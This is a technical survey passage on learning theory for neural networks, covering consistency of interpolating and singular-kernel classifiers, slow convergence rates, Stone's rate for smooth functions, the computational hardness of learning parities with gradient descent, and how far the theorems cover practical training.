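A classifier can fit every noisy label and still approach the Bayes risk if the regions where it predicts the wrong label shrink to nothing as the sample grows. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, prove that gradient descent produces such classifiers when the network is infinitely wide and deep and has a suitable activation. The same limit gives a useless classifier when the activation is ReLU. They leave the question open for finite networks.

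### Only the sign has to be right

Suppose the labels are 1 and −1, and each training and test label has a 10% chance of being flipped. The Bayes risk is then 10%, and the regression function f* is 0.8 or −0.8. Where f* = 0.8, a predictor that outputs 0.001 has almost as much squared error as one that outputs 0, but its classification is still optimal because a classifier uses only the sign. The theorems of Haas and colleagues on kernel interpolation are about squared error, so they don't settle the question for classification.

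Where the sign is wrong, the probability of a mistake is 90% instead of 10%. The excess risk is therefore 0.8 times the share of inputs that get the wrong sign.

The one-nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training point, so it fits every training label. In a large sample, the closest point almost always has the same correct label as the new input. The prediction is then wrong if exactly one of the two labels is flipped, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that the rule's limiting risk is at most twice the Bayes risk. A vote among the three nearest points would lower the risk to 12.2% in this example but would no longer fit every training label.

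### A failure in one dimension

Ji and colleagues prove that a much larger family of classifiers fails when there is only one input variable. Their theorem covers every function whose sign matches the label at each training point, even when the label is noisy, and stays the same between neighbouring points with equal labels. The function can take any values between neighbours with different labels.

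Suppose the inputs have a density on an interval, and the probability p(x) of the label 1 is continuous and differs from 0, 1/2 and 1 on a set of inputs with positive probability. Then there is a constant c > 0, depending only on the distribution, such that for n ≥ ln(1/δ)/c, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the family has a classification risk of at least R* + c. The bound holds for all these functions at once, so no method of choosing among them can avoid it.

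The proof starts with a short interval on which the correct label is always the same and p stays away from 0, 1/2 and 1. A constant fraction of the neighbouring pairs in this interval have two wrong labels, and the classifier is wrong throughout the gap between them. These gaps might be unusually short, so the proof also shows that only a small fraction of all gaps have a probability far below 1/n. The total probability of the gaps between wrong labels therefore doesn't shrink as n grows.

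With 10% of labels flipped, both labels are flipped in 1% of neighbouring pairs. The lengths of the gaps between neighbours don't depend on the labels, so about 1% of new inputs fall between two flipped labels, and the excess risk is at least about 0.8 percentage points. The one-nearest-neighbour rule has an excess risk of 8 points because it is also wrong around isolated flipped labels, whereas a function in this family can fit each of those with an arbitrarily narrow spike.

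Ji and colleagues don't show that trained networks belong to the family. They also stress that the result applies only in one dimension. In higher dimensions, two neighbouring points don't enclose a region, so the argument has no direct equivalent.

### A vote with infinite weights

A singular-kernel classifier predicts the sign of a weighted vote,

Σ y_i / ‖x − x_i‖^α,

where α > 0 and the sum runs over all training points. As x approaches a training point, that point's weight tends to infinity, so the classifier fits every label. At other inputs, every training point has a finite weight, and many of them can influence the prediction.

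The exponent determines how many. Inputs with a density in d dimensions have their i-th nearest neighbour at a distance of about (i/n)^(1/d), up to a constant, so its weight is about i^(−α/d) times that of the nearest neighbour. Adding up these weights gives three cases:

| Exponent | Sum of i^(−α/d) up to n | Points that decide the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α > d | stays bounded | a fixed number of neighbours |
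| α = d | grows like log n | ever more neighbours, but a vanishing share of the sample |
| α < d | grows like a power of n | the whole sample, including distant points |

With α = d, the vote behaves much like a nearest-neighbour average that satisfies Stone's two conditions. With a million training points, the nearest point has about 7% of the total weight, and the nearest thousand have about half. A flipped label can win the vote only in a small ball around its point. If 10% of labels are flipped, a rough calculation puts about 1.7% of all inputs in these balls at n = 1,000 and 0.9% at n = 1,000,000. The share tends to zero like 1/log n.

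In 1998, Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Adam Krzyżak divided the vote by the sum of the weights and proved that the resulting average converges to f* when the responses are bounded and the inputs have a density. *Consistent Interpolating Ensembles via the Manifold-Hilbert Kernel* (2022) notes that consistency for classification follows, because dividing the vote by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

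This result holds even in one dimension. It doesn't contradict Ji and colleagues, because the classifier can change sign between neighbours with equal labels. For example, if two neighbours among 1,000 evenly spaced points on an interval of length 1 have flipped labels, each has a weight of 2,000 halfway between them. Together they contribute 4,000 to the vote for the wrong label, but the other points contribute about 10,000 on average for the correct one, so the prediction there is right.

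Other exponents fail in different ways. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, study labels flipped with probability p, where the correct label is constant near almost every input. For α > d, the limiting share of inputs with the wrong sign is at least a constant times a power of p and at most of order p, up to logarithmic factors, so the error is small when the noise is small. For α < d, there are distributions on which a constant share of inputs gets the wrong sign however small p is, because distant points together carry more weight than nearby ones.

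In one of their experiments, 10% of the inputs lay between 0 and 1/4 with the correct label −1, and the rest lay between 3/4 and 1 with the correct label 1. With 2,000 training points, lowering α below 1 quickly raised the share of wrong signs to 10% at every noise level, so the classifier misclassified the whole smaller class. Raising α above 1 increased the error gradually, by an amount that depended on the noise.

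### Infinitely wide and deep networks

Radhakrishnan and colleagues show that some neural networks become singular-kernel classifiers. They consider fully connected networks without biases and first let the width tend to infinity. Gradient descent on squared loss then gives the minimum-norm interpolant for the tangent kernel, if one ignores the network's random initial output. Next they let the number of layers L tend to infinity and classify by the sign of the prediction.

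The result depends on three averages of the activation φ over a standard normal variable z:

A = E[φ(z)], A′ = E[φ′(z)] and B′ = E[φ′(z)²].

Here φ is scaled so that E[φ(z)²] = 1, which is possible for the usual activations.

| Condition | Classifier at infinite depth | Example of φ, before scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ≠ 0 | majority vote of the whole sample | ReLU |
| A = 0 and A′ = 0 | one nearest neighbour | x² − 1 |
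| A = 0 and A′ ≠ 0 | singular kernel, α = −2 log(A′²)/log(B′) | tanh, with α ≈ 0.9 |

In the borderline case B′ = 1, Radhakrishnan and colleagues show that the ReLU gives a majority vote, but they leave open whether every other activation with A ≠ 0 does. For B′ < 1, they add a small ridge penalty, let the depth tend to infinity, and then let the penalty tend to zero.

The singular-kernel classifier is consistent if α = d. For d ≥ 2, a cubic polynomial achieves this:

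φ(x) = q(x³ − 3x)/√6 + √(1 − 2q²)·(x² − 1)/√2 + qx, with q = 2^(−d/4).

For d = 2, the activation function simplifies to (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12. For d = 1, Radhakrishnan and colleagues give a polynomial of degree seven. The exponent for tanh is smaller than any possible dimension, so distant points have too much influence.

### How depth creates the singularity

For inputs of length 1, the inner product z = x·x′ measures their similarity, and each layer replaces it with a new value. With the cubic activation for d = 2, the new value is

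(z + z³)/2.

Identical inputs have z = 1 and stay there. If two inputs are close, with z = 1 − s for a small s, each layer roughly doubles the distance from 1. After about log₂(1/s) layers, the similarity is no longer close to 1, and it then falls towards zero, where each further layer roughly halves it. After L layers it is therefore of order

2^(−L)/s = 2·2^(−L)/‖x − x′‖²,

because s = ‖x − x′‖²/2. The tangent kernel has the same singularity, with an additional factor of L + 1. The factors that depend on L are the same for every pair of different inputs, so they don't affect the sign.

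Finding an interpolant normally requires solving n simultaneous equations, because fitting one label changes the predictions at the other training points. When the network is very deep, the kernel between different training points becomes negligible compared with its value at identical inputs. Each training point's coefficient is then proportional to its own label, and the prediction becomes the weighted vote.

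The other two classifiers arise in the same way. With the activation (x² − 1)/√2, each layer squares the similarity. If the nearest training point has similarity 0.9 and the next has 0.8, after five layers the first value is 43 times the second, and with more layers the prediction comes to depend only on the nearest point. With ReLU, the kernel between any two different inputs tends to a quarter of its value at identical inputs as layers are added. Every training point then has the same weight, so if 60% of the training labels are 1, the network predicts 1 at every new input.

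### How far the theorem reaches

The journal version, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2023), *Wide and deep neural networks achieve consistency for classification*, has "consistency" in its title where the preprint has "optimality". The theorem allows any amount of label noise, but it doesn't establish universal consistency in the full sense because it requires the inputs to have a density on the part of a d-dimensional unit sphere where no coordinate is negative. Scaling every coordinate to lie between 0 and 1, appending a constant 1 and dividing by the resulting vector's length moves bounded data there, but it doesn't create a density if the original inputs lack one. If the same input appears in the sample with both labels, no function can fit every label.

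The activation also has to match the dimension of the data. In an experiment by Barzilai and colleagues with points on a sphere in three-dimensional space, the best exponent was 2, the dimension of the surface. Real data may lie close to a surface whose dimension is unknown. The results of Barzilai and colleagues suggest that overestimating the dimension is safer, since the error then depends on the noise. *Consistent Interpolating Ensembles via the Manifold-Hilbert Kernel* proves consistency for a similar kernel on smooth curved spaces, but that kernel is specific to the space.

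In high dimensions, the activation that achieves the Bayes risk is also very close to one that does not. For d = 40, q is 1/1,024, so the cubic is nearly equal to (x² − 1)/√2, the activation that gives the one-nearest-neighbour rule. At infinite depth, this small difference in activation raises the risk from the Bayes risk of 10% to 18%.

A more serious limitation is that the outputs shrink to zero with depth. For d = 2, the prediction at a new input is the weighted vote times a factor of order L/4^L, which is about 10⁻¹¹ at 20 layers. The random output of an untrained network is of order 1, and at this depth training hardly changes it at inputs away from the training points. The sign of a single trained network's output would therefore be almost entirely random at new inputs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues omit the initial output and describe this as averaging the predictions of infinitely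 many infinitely wide networks. Subtracting a single network's initial output from its prediction would have the same effect.

Shrinking outputs also make the network useless for regression. In the example with 10% flipped labels, its excess squared risk is about 0.64, the same as always predicting zero. The outputs don't give useful label probabilities either, unlike those of Ji and colleagues' early-stopped network. Dividing the outputs by the sum of the weights would fix both problems. In the limit, a second network trained on the same inputs with every label set to 1 would output this sum, up to the same factor.

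The order of the limits also matters, because a learning rule needs a finite width and depth for each sample size n, and the theorem doesn't provide them. In the theorem, the width tends to infinity first, then the depth, and then n. A finite network would have to approximate its kernel closely enough to get the sign of these tiny outputs right.

### Finite networks

Radhakrishnan and colleagues ask whether finite networks that fit all their training labels can be consistent, and with which activations. Ko and Huo present their theorem as an answer, but it concerns global minimisers rather than the networks that gradient descent produces, and its proof is flawed.

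Other results cover gradient descent, but only for restricted kinds of data. Spencer Frei, Niladri Chatterji and Peter Bartlett proved in 2022 that a network with one hidden layer and a smoothed leaky ReLU activation can fit noisy labels and still classify nearly optimally. They assume that the data come from two well-separated classes and that the dimension is much larger than the sample size. Ko and Huo note that most work of this kind makes similarly restrictive assumptions.

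The dimension of the data also seems to matter for finite networks. Guy Kornowski, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir (2023) found that, under various assumptions, overfitting in ReLU networks with one hidden layer is tempered for one-dimensional data and benign in high dimensions. Itamar Harel and colleagues (2024) proved that overfitting is tempered for deep networks with binary weights, both for the smallest network that fits the noisy labels and for one drawn at random from all those that fit. Neither network comes from gradient descent.

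The tempered overfitting that Mallinar and colleagues saw in fully trained deep networks became benign when they stopped training early.

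## How much data and computation does consistency cost?

Universal consistency puts no limit on how much data a rule needs. For any rule and any rate of convergence, however slow, some distribution makes the rule converge more slowly. A guaranteed rate requires assumptions about the regression function f*, and even for smooth functions the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of input variables. Learning can also require too much computation, even when little data is needed. A few dozen examples completely determine some functions, yet gradient descent on an ordinary network can't learn them in any reasonable time.

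### No rate holds for every distribution

Devroye (1982) proved the slow-rate theorem for classification in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*. For any rule, any sequence a_n that tends to zero, and any R* between 0 and 1/2, there is a distribution with Bayes risk R* on which the rule's probability of error exceeds R* + a_n for infinitely many n. For example, a_n could be 1/log log n, which is still about 0.18 at n = 10¹⁰⁰.

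The idea of the proof is easiest to see without noise. Let the input take the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let a fair coin flip decide each value's label in advance. The sample contains no information about the labels of values it misses, so any rule gets each of these labels wrong with probability 1/2. Let u_n be the expected total probability of the values missing from a sample of size n. Averaged over the coin flips, these values add u_n/2 to the rule's expected error.

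The theorem needs one fixed labelling, not an average over labellings. The error on missing values averages u_n/2 and can't exceed u_n, so at least a third of all labellings give an error of u_n/4 or more. This is true at every n, so at least a third of all labellings give such an error at infinitely many n.

We still need to make u_n shrink slowly. We can divide a probability of 1/2 equally among a trillion values. After a million examples, about 99.99995% of these values are still unseen, so u_n is still almost 1/2. We then divide a probability of 1/4 among a much larger group of values, 1/8 among an even larger group, and so on. If the groups grow fast enough, u_n stays above 4a_n for all large n.

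The same argument works for regression, because any prediction of a random 0 or 1 at a missing value has an expected squared error of at least 1/4. It also works for inputs that are uniform on an interval, with a short subinterval in place of each value. In their textbook chapter *Slow Rates of Convergence*, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) call it disappointing that no classification rule approaches the Bayes risk at a specified rate for all distributions.

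The bad labelling depends on the rule, so another rule may do well on it, but the labelling stays the same for every sample size n. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) contrast this with minimax bounds, which give the largest error over a class of distributions at each n, so the worst distribution may change with n.

### Smooth functions in many dimensions

Rates become possible if f* is smooth. For a whole number p, a function is (p, C)-smooth if its partial derivatives of order p − 1 change by at most C times the distance moved. For p = 1, this means that the function itself changes by at most C times the distance. Stone's rate, the best possible worst-case excess risk for such functions, is of order

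n^(−2p/(2p+d)).

The exponent comes from balancing two errors. If we divide the input region into cubes of side s and fit a polynomial of degree p − 1 on each, the squared approximation error is of order s^(2p). Each cube contains about nsᵈ examples, so noise adds an error of order 1/(nsᵈ). The two errors are equal at s = n^(−1/(2p+d)), where both are of the order of Stone's rate.

No rule can do better in the worst case, because f* might have a bump of height about sᵖ in every cube, pointing up or down at random. With the same s, the examples in a cube are too few and too noisy to reliably show the bump's direction. Any rule therefore gets the direction wrong in a constant fraction of the cubes, and its squared error in those cubes is of order s^(2p).

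For p = 1 and d = 10, the exponent is −1/6, so halving the excess risk takes 2⁶ = 64 times as much data, and reducing it to a tenth takes a million times as much. The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the excess risk at Stone's rate.

| Smoothness | d = 1 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 1 | 2.8 times | 64 times | 2 × 10¹⁵ times |
| p = 2 | 2.4 times | 11 times | 67 million times |
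| p = 5 | 2.1 times | 4 times | 2,048 times |

Stone's rate is a minimax rate, and Antos and Lugosi point out that minimax lower bounds alone don't rule out an error that falls exponentially fast for every fixed distribution in the class. But the 2002 textbook by Györfi and his co-authors shows that no rule can do much better than Stone's rate on every fixed smooth function. For any rule and any sequence b_n tending to zero, some fixed (p, C)-smooth function has an excess risk above b_n times Stone's rate for infinitely many n.

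### What gradient descent achieves for smooth functions

Drews and Kohler's consistency theorem for gradient descent covers every distribution with finite E[Y²], so it can't include a rate. For p-smooth functions of d variables, Kohler proves that a similar network has an expected excess risk of at most order n^(−2p/(2p+d)+ε), for any ε > 0. He assumes bounded inputs, p ≥ 1/2, and responses whose extreme values are about as rare as a normal distribution's. Earlier theorems for gradient descent on such networks came within a factor of n^ε of Stone's rate, n^(−2p/(2p+d)), only for p = 1/2.

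The guarantee requires the number of subnetworks computed in parallel to grow faster than n¹⁸⁶ for p = 1 and d = 1, and faster than n to the power 1,344,966 for p = 1 and d = 10. The number of training steps grows as the cube of the number of subnetworks, up to a logarithmic factor. Kohler and Krzyżak (2025), in *Statistically guided deep learning*, acknowledge that nobody can compute this estimate in practice. They prove the same rate for a version that chooses the step size from the data. This version repeatedly doubles the planned number of steps, and shrinks the step size to match, until the gradients are small enough, the final empirical risk is at most slightly above its average during training, and the weights have stayed close to their starting values.

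In August 2026, Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer replaced the ε in the exponent with a power of log n. Their paper, *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, starts from a fully connected network with L hidden layers of logistic neurons. Before training, each neuron after the first hidden layer keeps connections to r randomly chosen neurons in the previous layer, and its other incoming weights are permanently set to zero. Each neuron in the last hidden layer is then the output of a small random network.

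Each training step starts with a step size of 1/n, which is halved until the empirical risk falls by at least half the step size times the squared length of the gradient, or until the step size reaches a fixed minimum. Training ends when the step sizes add up to 1, so it takes at least n steps.

The expected excess risk is then at most a constant times

(log n)^(4dL+3) · n^(−2p/(2p+d)).

The width and the number of steps are both polynomial in n, but the powers are again enormous. As in Drews and Kohler's proof, some random subnetworks must start with all their weights close to certain target values. Here the permitted distance is only about n⁻³, and a subnetwork can have up to L·r^(L−1)·(d+1) weights. For p = 1, the width must grow faster than n²⁶ when d = 1 and faster than n to the power 40 billion when d = 10. For d = 10, the logarithmic factor is (log n)¹⁶³, and even ignoring the constant,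 the bound drops below 1 only when n exceeds roughly 10^3,860.

A far smaller version worked well in simulations with one input. It had four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons with r = 8. A held-out fifth of the data determined the range of the first-layer weights and the stopping time. The target was a curve made of four polynomial pieces. The table shows the median squared distance from the curve over 50 samples, at the higher of two noise levels.

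| Method | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pruned network | 0.0086 | 0.0056 | 0.0035 |
| Standard network, 1 hidden layer | 0.0199 | 0.0193 | 0.0178 |
| Standard network, 3 hidden layers | 0.0136 | 0.0067 | 0.0037 |
| Smoothing spline | 0.0076 | 0.0053 | 0.0033 |

The standard networks used the Adam optimiser. At the lower noise level and n = 400, a standard network with five hidden layers had an error of 0.0014, against 0.0018 for the pruned network. The simulations don't test the method with many inputs, where in theory it needs the most data and computation.

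Convergence can be much faster if the inputs lie near a surface of lower dimension d*. The pruning paper proves that d* then replaces d in the exponent, again up to logarithmic factors. With ten inputs near a two-dimensional surface and p = 1, halving the excess risk takes 4 times the data instead of 64. The theorem requires the inputs to stay within slightly less than n^(−1/(2p+d*)) of the surface, a distance that shrinks as n grows. If data scatter around a surface by a fixed amount, the theorem covers them only up to some sample size. The range of the starting weights also depends on p and d*, which are usually unknown.

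### Functions built from simpler ones

Another way to avoid the slow rates is to assume that f* is a composition of functions with few inputs, such as

f*(x) = g₁(g₂(x₁, x₂), g₃(x₃, x₄)).

Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that the ReLU network with the lowest empirical risk, under a limit on the number of nonzero weights, can exploit this structure. If every component function has at most K inputs and is (p, C)-smooth with p ≥ 1, the excess risk is of order n^(−2p/(2p+K)), up to logarithmic factors. The exponent no longer depends on d, the total number of inputs. For a function of ten variables composed of two-variable functions with p = 1, halving the excess risk takes 4 times the data. Deep networks suit this problem because composing networks produces another network, so one network can contain a small part for each component function.

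This theorem is about a global minimiser, which is NP-hard to find in general. Kohler leaves open whether his result for gradient descent extends to compositions. The result gives little reason to expect that it does, because random features achieve the same rate and can't adapt to an unknown composition. *Position* (2025), which argues that deep learning theory must take compositional structure into account, notes that deep networks can represent these compositions efficiently, but that learning them from examples can be computationally intractable.

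If secure cryptography exists, gradient descent can't always find the global minimiser efficiently. Networks of polynomial size can represent every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. If gradient descent always found the minimiser quickly, it could learn all these functions, as Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*. But some of them are cryptographic functions designed to look random to any efficient algorithm, and if they are secure, no efficient learner can learn them.

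### Parities

A parity function shows how much the data and computation needed for learning can differ. The input is d random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in an unknown subset S of the positions is even or odd. A parity is a composition of functions of two bits, and a ReLU network with one hidden layer of about 3d/2 neurons can represent it exactly.

Every universally consistent rule eventually learns any parity, because there are only 2ᵈ possible inputs. But for d = 30, there are about a billion inputs, and after 100 million examples a rule that memorises labels has stored the labels of only 9% of them. Nearby inputs don't help much, because changing any one of the bits in the parity reverses the label.

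Gaussian elimination needs only about d examples. Let v_i be 1 if position i is in S and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives one linear equation in the unknown v_i, with arithmetic modulo 2. Suppose d = 3 and the sample contains the inputs 110, 011 and 111 with the labels 1, 1 and 0. The equations are

v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 1 and v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0.

The first and third equations give v₃ = 1. The second then gives v₂ = 0, and the first gives v₁ = 1, so S contains positions 1 and 3. When d = 30, a set of 40 random examples determines S with a probability above 99.9%, and a computer solves the equations almost instantly.

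Elimination fails if some labels are wrong, because one false equation can spoil the whole solution. Trying all 2ᵈ subsets and keeping the one that fits best still works. For d = 30 with 10% of the labels flipped, 350 examples are enough for this search to identify S with 99.9% probability. But the number of subsets doubles with each additional bit, and computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn noisy parities.

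### Why the gradient contains so little information

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 10d neurons on random parities of d-bit inputs, without noise. Learning became harder as d increased, and at about d = 30 accuracy stayed at chance for as long as they trained.

Their explanation is that the gradient is almost the same for every parity. Write the bits and labels as 1 and −1, and let h(x) be the label. Under squared loss, the derivative of the risk with respect to a weight w is

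2E[f(x)·∂f(x)/∂w] − 2E[h(x)·∂f(x)/∂w].

Only the second term depends on the target, and it is proportional to the correlation between h and ∂f/∂w. There are 2ᵈ parities, and any two are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of ∂f/∂w with all the parities add up to its mean square, E[(∂f/∂w)²]. The average squared correlation is 1/2ᵈ of this total, which makes a typical correlation smaller than the derivative's root mean square by a factor of 2^(d/2).

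For d = 30, the part of the derivative that depends on S is about 0.003% of the derivative's typical size. A gradient averaged over b examples has a relative sampling error of about 1/√b, so detecting that part takes about a billion examples per step. The calculation applies to any architecture and any weights chosen independently of S, so a deeper or wider network doesn't avoid the problem.

Parity can be hard to learn even when bad local minima don't obstruct learning. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves this for a model that computes the parity of all d bits with a tree of small tensors instead of a standard network. At some points where the model has half learned the parity, moving the weights a small distance t lowers the loss by at most about t^(d/2). With d = 100 and t = 0.1, that is 10⁻⁵⁰.

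### Statistical queries

The same counting argument applies to many methods besides gradient descent. In the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993, a learner chooses a function Φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives its mean over the distribution, with an error of up to τ. The learner can base each query on the previous answers, but it never sees individual examples.

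When the target is a parity, the answer to any query depends on the target only through a single correlation, as the gradient does. At most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ with the query. The same answer is valid for all the others, so the query doesn't distinguish between them. Finding a random parity therefore takes about 2ᵈτ² queries. For d = 50 and τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of the roughly 10¹⁵ parities, so the learner needs about a billion queries. Gaussian elimination avoids this bound because it uses individual examples.

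Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove a version of the bound for gradient descent, assuming each step uses the exact gradient of the expected loss plus a little random noise. If the network's size is polynomial in d, then for large d, training with fewer than 2^(d/10) steps gives an accuracy of at most 1/2 + 2^(−d/10). The result allows step sizes and gradients as large as 2^(d/10) and noise variance as small as 2^(−d/10). This threshold of 2^(d/10) steps is only 1,024 at d = 100, but about 10³⁰ at d = 1,000.

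The bound holds for any starting weights, as long as they don't depend on S. Without noise, the proof would fail, because a specially designed network could amplify tiny differences between gradients until they mattered.

### Networks that imitate other learners

Abbe and Sandon also prove that if some algorithm learns a class of functions of d bits in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, then some network of polynomial size reaches almost the same accuracy when trained by stochastic gradient descent for polynomially many steps. This includes parities, because the network can carry out Gaussian elimination. A NeurIPS meta-review of *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), the conference version of the paper, gives the network's size as order d² and its depth as order log d.

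The network's starting weights encode a circuit that carries out the algorithm, and some of its weights serve as memory. The circuit controls how the gradient on each example changes the memory weights, so that each training step performs one stage of the algorithm.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The architecture and starting weights are designed for the purpose. They can't depend on the target function, but they do contain the algorithm, or a general procedure that covers every algorithm within a fixed polynomial limit on time and data.
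- Each step uses a single new example.
- In general, each input comes with one or two additional random bits, though parities don't need them.
- Any errors in the weight updates must be small. The proof allows up to 1/(d²T) per weight and step, where T is the number of steps.

One could make such a network imitate a nearest-neighbour vote on inputs rounded to finitely many bits, and the vote's guarantees would then hold for the network at that precision. But this would be little evidence about ordinary training, because the starting weights would already contain the learning method. A NeurIPS reviewer of the same paper called the result basic and worth publishing, but doubted whether it is relevant to the networks people use in practice.

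Abbe and colleagues (2021) show that training a suitable network on batches of more than one example can still imitate any learner that uses samples, provided that the batch size b and the gradient precision ρ satisfy bρ < 1/8. If b is much larger than (log d)/ρ², and the model size and number of steps are polynomial, training can do no more than statistical queries can. When each gradient entry is rounded to a multiple of 1/256, for example, batches of up to 31 examples allow the imitation, and batches much larger than 65,536·log d rule it out. Gradient descent on the whole sample follows the same pattern, with the sample size in place of b. Precision matters because a batch average can contain all the information about its examples, but coarse rounding loses that information.

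Despite these results, parities can still be hard for ordinary networks to learn. If the starting weights are independent and identically distributed, parities over subsets of the same size are equally hard by symmetry. Abbe and Sandon use this to extend their lower bound for noisy gradient descent from random parities to any typical parity. They conjecture that a target is also hard for gradient descent without added noise if its correlation with randomly initialised networks is small enough.

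### Which targets gradient training learns efficiently

Standard training is feasible only for parities of a few bits. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) summarises what is known and conjectured about learning a parity of k out of d bits. Researchers conjecture that, for k ≥ 2, a fully connected network of bounded size with a rotation-invariant starting distribution needs at least about d^(k−1) training steps with fresh examples. They have proved this only under additional assumptions, such as noisy gradients. With d = 1,000, and ignoring constants, the conjectured minimum is 1,000 steps for two bits, a million for three and 10¹⁵ for six.

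Giving a model part of the answer can make the problem much easier. A model given one bit of a three-bit parity has only a two-bit parity left to learn, which takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d. The 2025 paper uses this to construct a task on which revealing part of the solution during training succeeds, while ordinary fine-tuning followed by standard reinforcement learning fails.

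Some targets contain such intermediate steps themselves. With bits written as 1 and −1, consider

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The first term gives the gradient a strong signal about x₁. Once the network depends on x₁, it can detect x₂ through the second term, and then x₃ through the third. Emmanuel Abbe and several colleagues called this structure the staircase property in 2021. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone provides no such signal, because the label is uncorrelated with each bit and each pair of bits. According to *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026), two-layer networks quickly learn functions with the staircase property or a more general version of it, while functions whose higher-order terms can't be built from lower-order ones take superpolynomially more updates.

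The same paper describes a similar measure for continuous inputs, the information exponent. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed and the target depends on only one direction in input space. One can write the target as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under the normal distribution. The information exponent is the degree of the first nonzero term after the constant, and the number of examples needed grows with it. A target with a linear term has exponent 1 and is easy to learn, because training can find the relevant direction from even a small linear term.

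*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes an earlier proof that gradient descent learns sparse parities in polynomial time with a network whose width doesn't depend on d. The gradient is slightly different for the bits that determine the parity, and training gradually amplifies this difference, but accuracy barely changes for a long time.

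## Do the theorems cover the training used in practice?

The consistency theorems of Drews and Kohler and of Ji and colleagues do not cover ordinary training, and most of the failure theorems don't either. A typical procedure starts with small random weights and zero biases, trains every layer with Adam or a similar optimizer, and ends when the validation error stops improving. The table compares each of these choices with the nearest theorem.

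| Ingredient | Usual choice | Covered by | Nearest result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers trained | all | consistency theorem | Drews and Kohler train every layer, but the inner weights barely move |
| Starting biases | zero | counterexample | Holzmüller and Steinwart, for one hidden layer and few or no inputs near zero |
| Width | hundreds or thousands of neurons | neither | for 1,000 examples, the consistency proofs need 10²⁰ neurons or millions of subnetworks |
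| Number of steps | thousands to millions | neither | about 4 steps in one proof and 10³⁶ in the other |
| Optimiser | Adam | counterexample | with fixed settings, Adam misses the mean of asymmetric data |
| Weight decay | on most weights | neither | Drews and Kohler penalise only the output weights |
| Stopping | validation set | consistency theorem | holds if some stopping time is good at each sample size |
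| Depth | up to a hundred layers or more | neither | consistency for fixed depth, failure if depth grows too fast for the width |
| Architecture | convolutional network or transformer | neither | convergence rates for restricted distributions |

Each theorem holds only when all its conditions are met, so the favourable rows can't be combined into one guarantee. For example, Drews and Kohler's result doesn't apply if Adam replaces gradient descent. The counterexamples are just as specific, and the one for zero biases doesn't cover deep networks or Adam.

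### Weights that stay near their start

The most important difference is how far the weights move. The consistency proofs work only when the weights can be treated as approximately constant during training. In practice, training changes the features that the hidden layers compute, and *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes this feature learning as training in which the weights change too much for that approximation.

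The algorithm in Kohler and Krzyżak's *Statistically guided deep learning* normally keeps a network's weights close to their starting values. It accepts a step size only if the squared distance between the starting and current weights stays below 10·(log n)/n, where n is the number of examples. For 100 examples, that allows a total distance of 0.68. One of the paper's networks has 136,000 weights, so the root-mean-square change per weight is at most 0.002, although the first-layer weights start anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000.

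The proofs need this restriction to treat the network as nearly linear in its weights and to limit how complicated the trained function can be.

A large network can still learn features. According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, the scale of the starting weights, the learning rate and the output scaling together determine whether an infinitely wide network learns features. Even a single gradient step can improve on random features if the learning rate is large enough, though the proofs make many specific assumptions.

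### Training as a moving distribution of neurons

Mean-field theory describes wide networks whose weights do move. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study a network with one hidden layer that averages its m neurons,

f(x) = (1/m) Σ s(x; θ_i),

where θ_i holds all the weights of neuron i and s(x; θ_i) is its contribution. Because of the factor 1/m, the neurons have to move a fixed distance to change the prediction by a fixed amount, however many there are. In the tangent-kernel setting the factor is 1/√m, and tiny movements are enough.

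The order of the neurons doesn't matter, so the distribution ρ of their weights determines the network. Its risk under squared loss is

R(ρ) = E[Y²] + 2∫V(θ) dρ(θ) + ∫∫U(θ, θ′) dρ(θ) dρ(θ′),

with V(θ) = −E[Y·s(X; θ)] and U(θ, θ′) = E[s(X; θ)·s(X; θ′)]. The first integral is low when neurons correlate with the response, and the second is high when they duplicate one another. This risk is convex in ρ, because mixing two distributions of neurons averages their predictions.

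Convexity alone does not make training succeed. To get from one distribution to a better one in a straight line, some neurons would have to vanish and reappear elsewhere. Gradient descent can only move them continuously, and the way there may lead uphill. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to the particles of a gas. They prove that as the width grows and the step size shrinks, stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at every step follows the equation

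∂ρ/∂t = 2∇·(ρ∇Ψ), where Ψ(θ) = V(θ) + ∫U(θ, θ′) dρ(θ′).

Each neuron moves downhill on Ψ, which changes as the other neurons move. The approximation is accurate when the width is much larger than D, the number of weights per neuron, and the step size is much smaller than 1/D.

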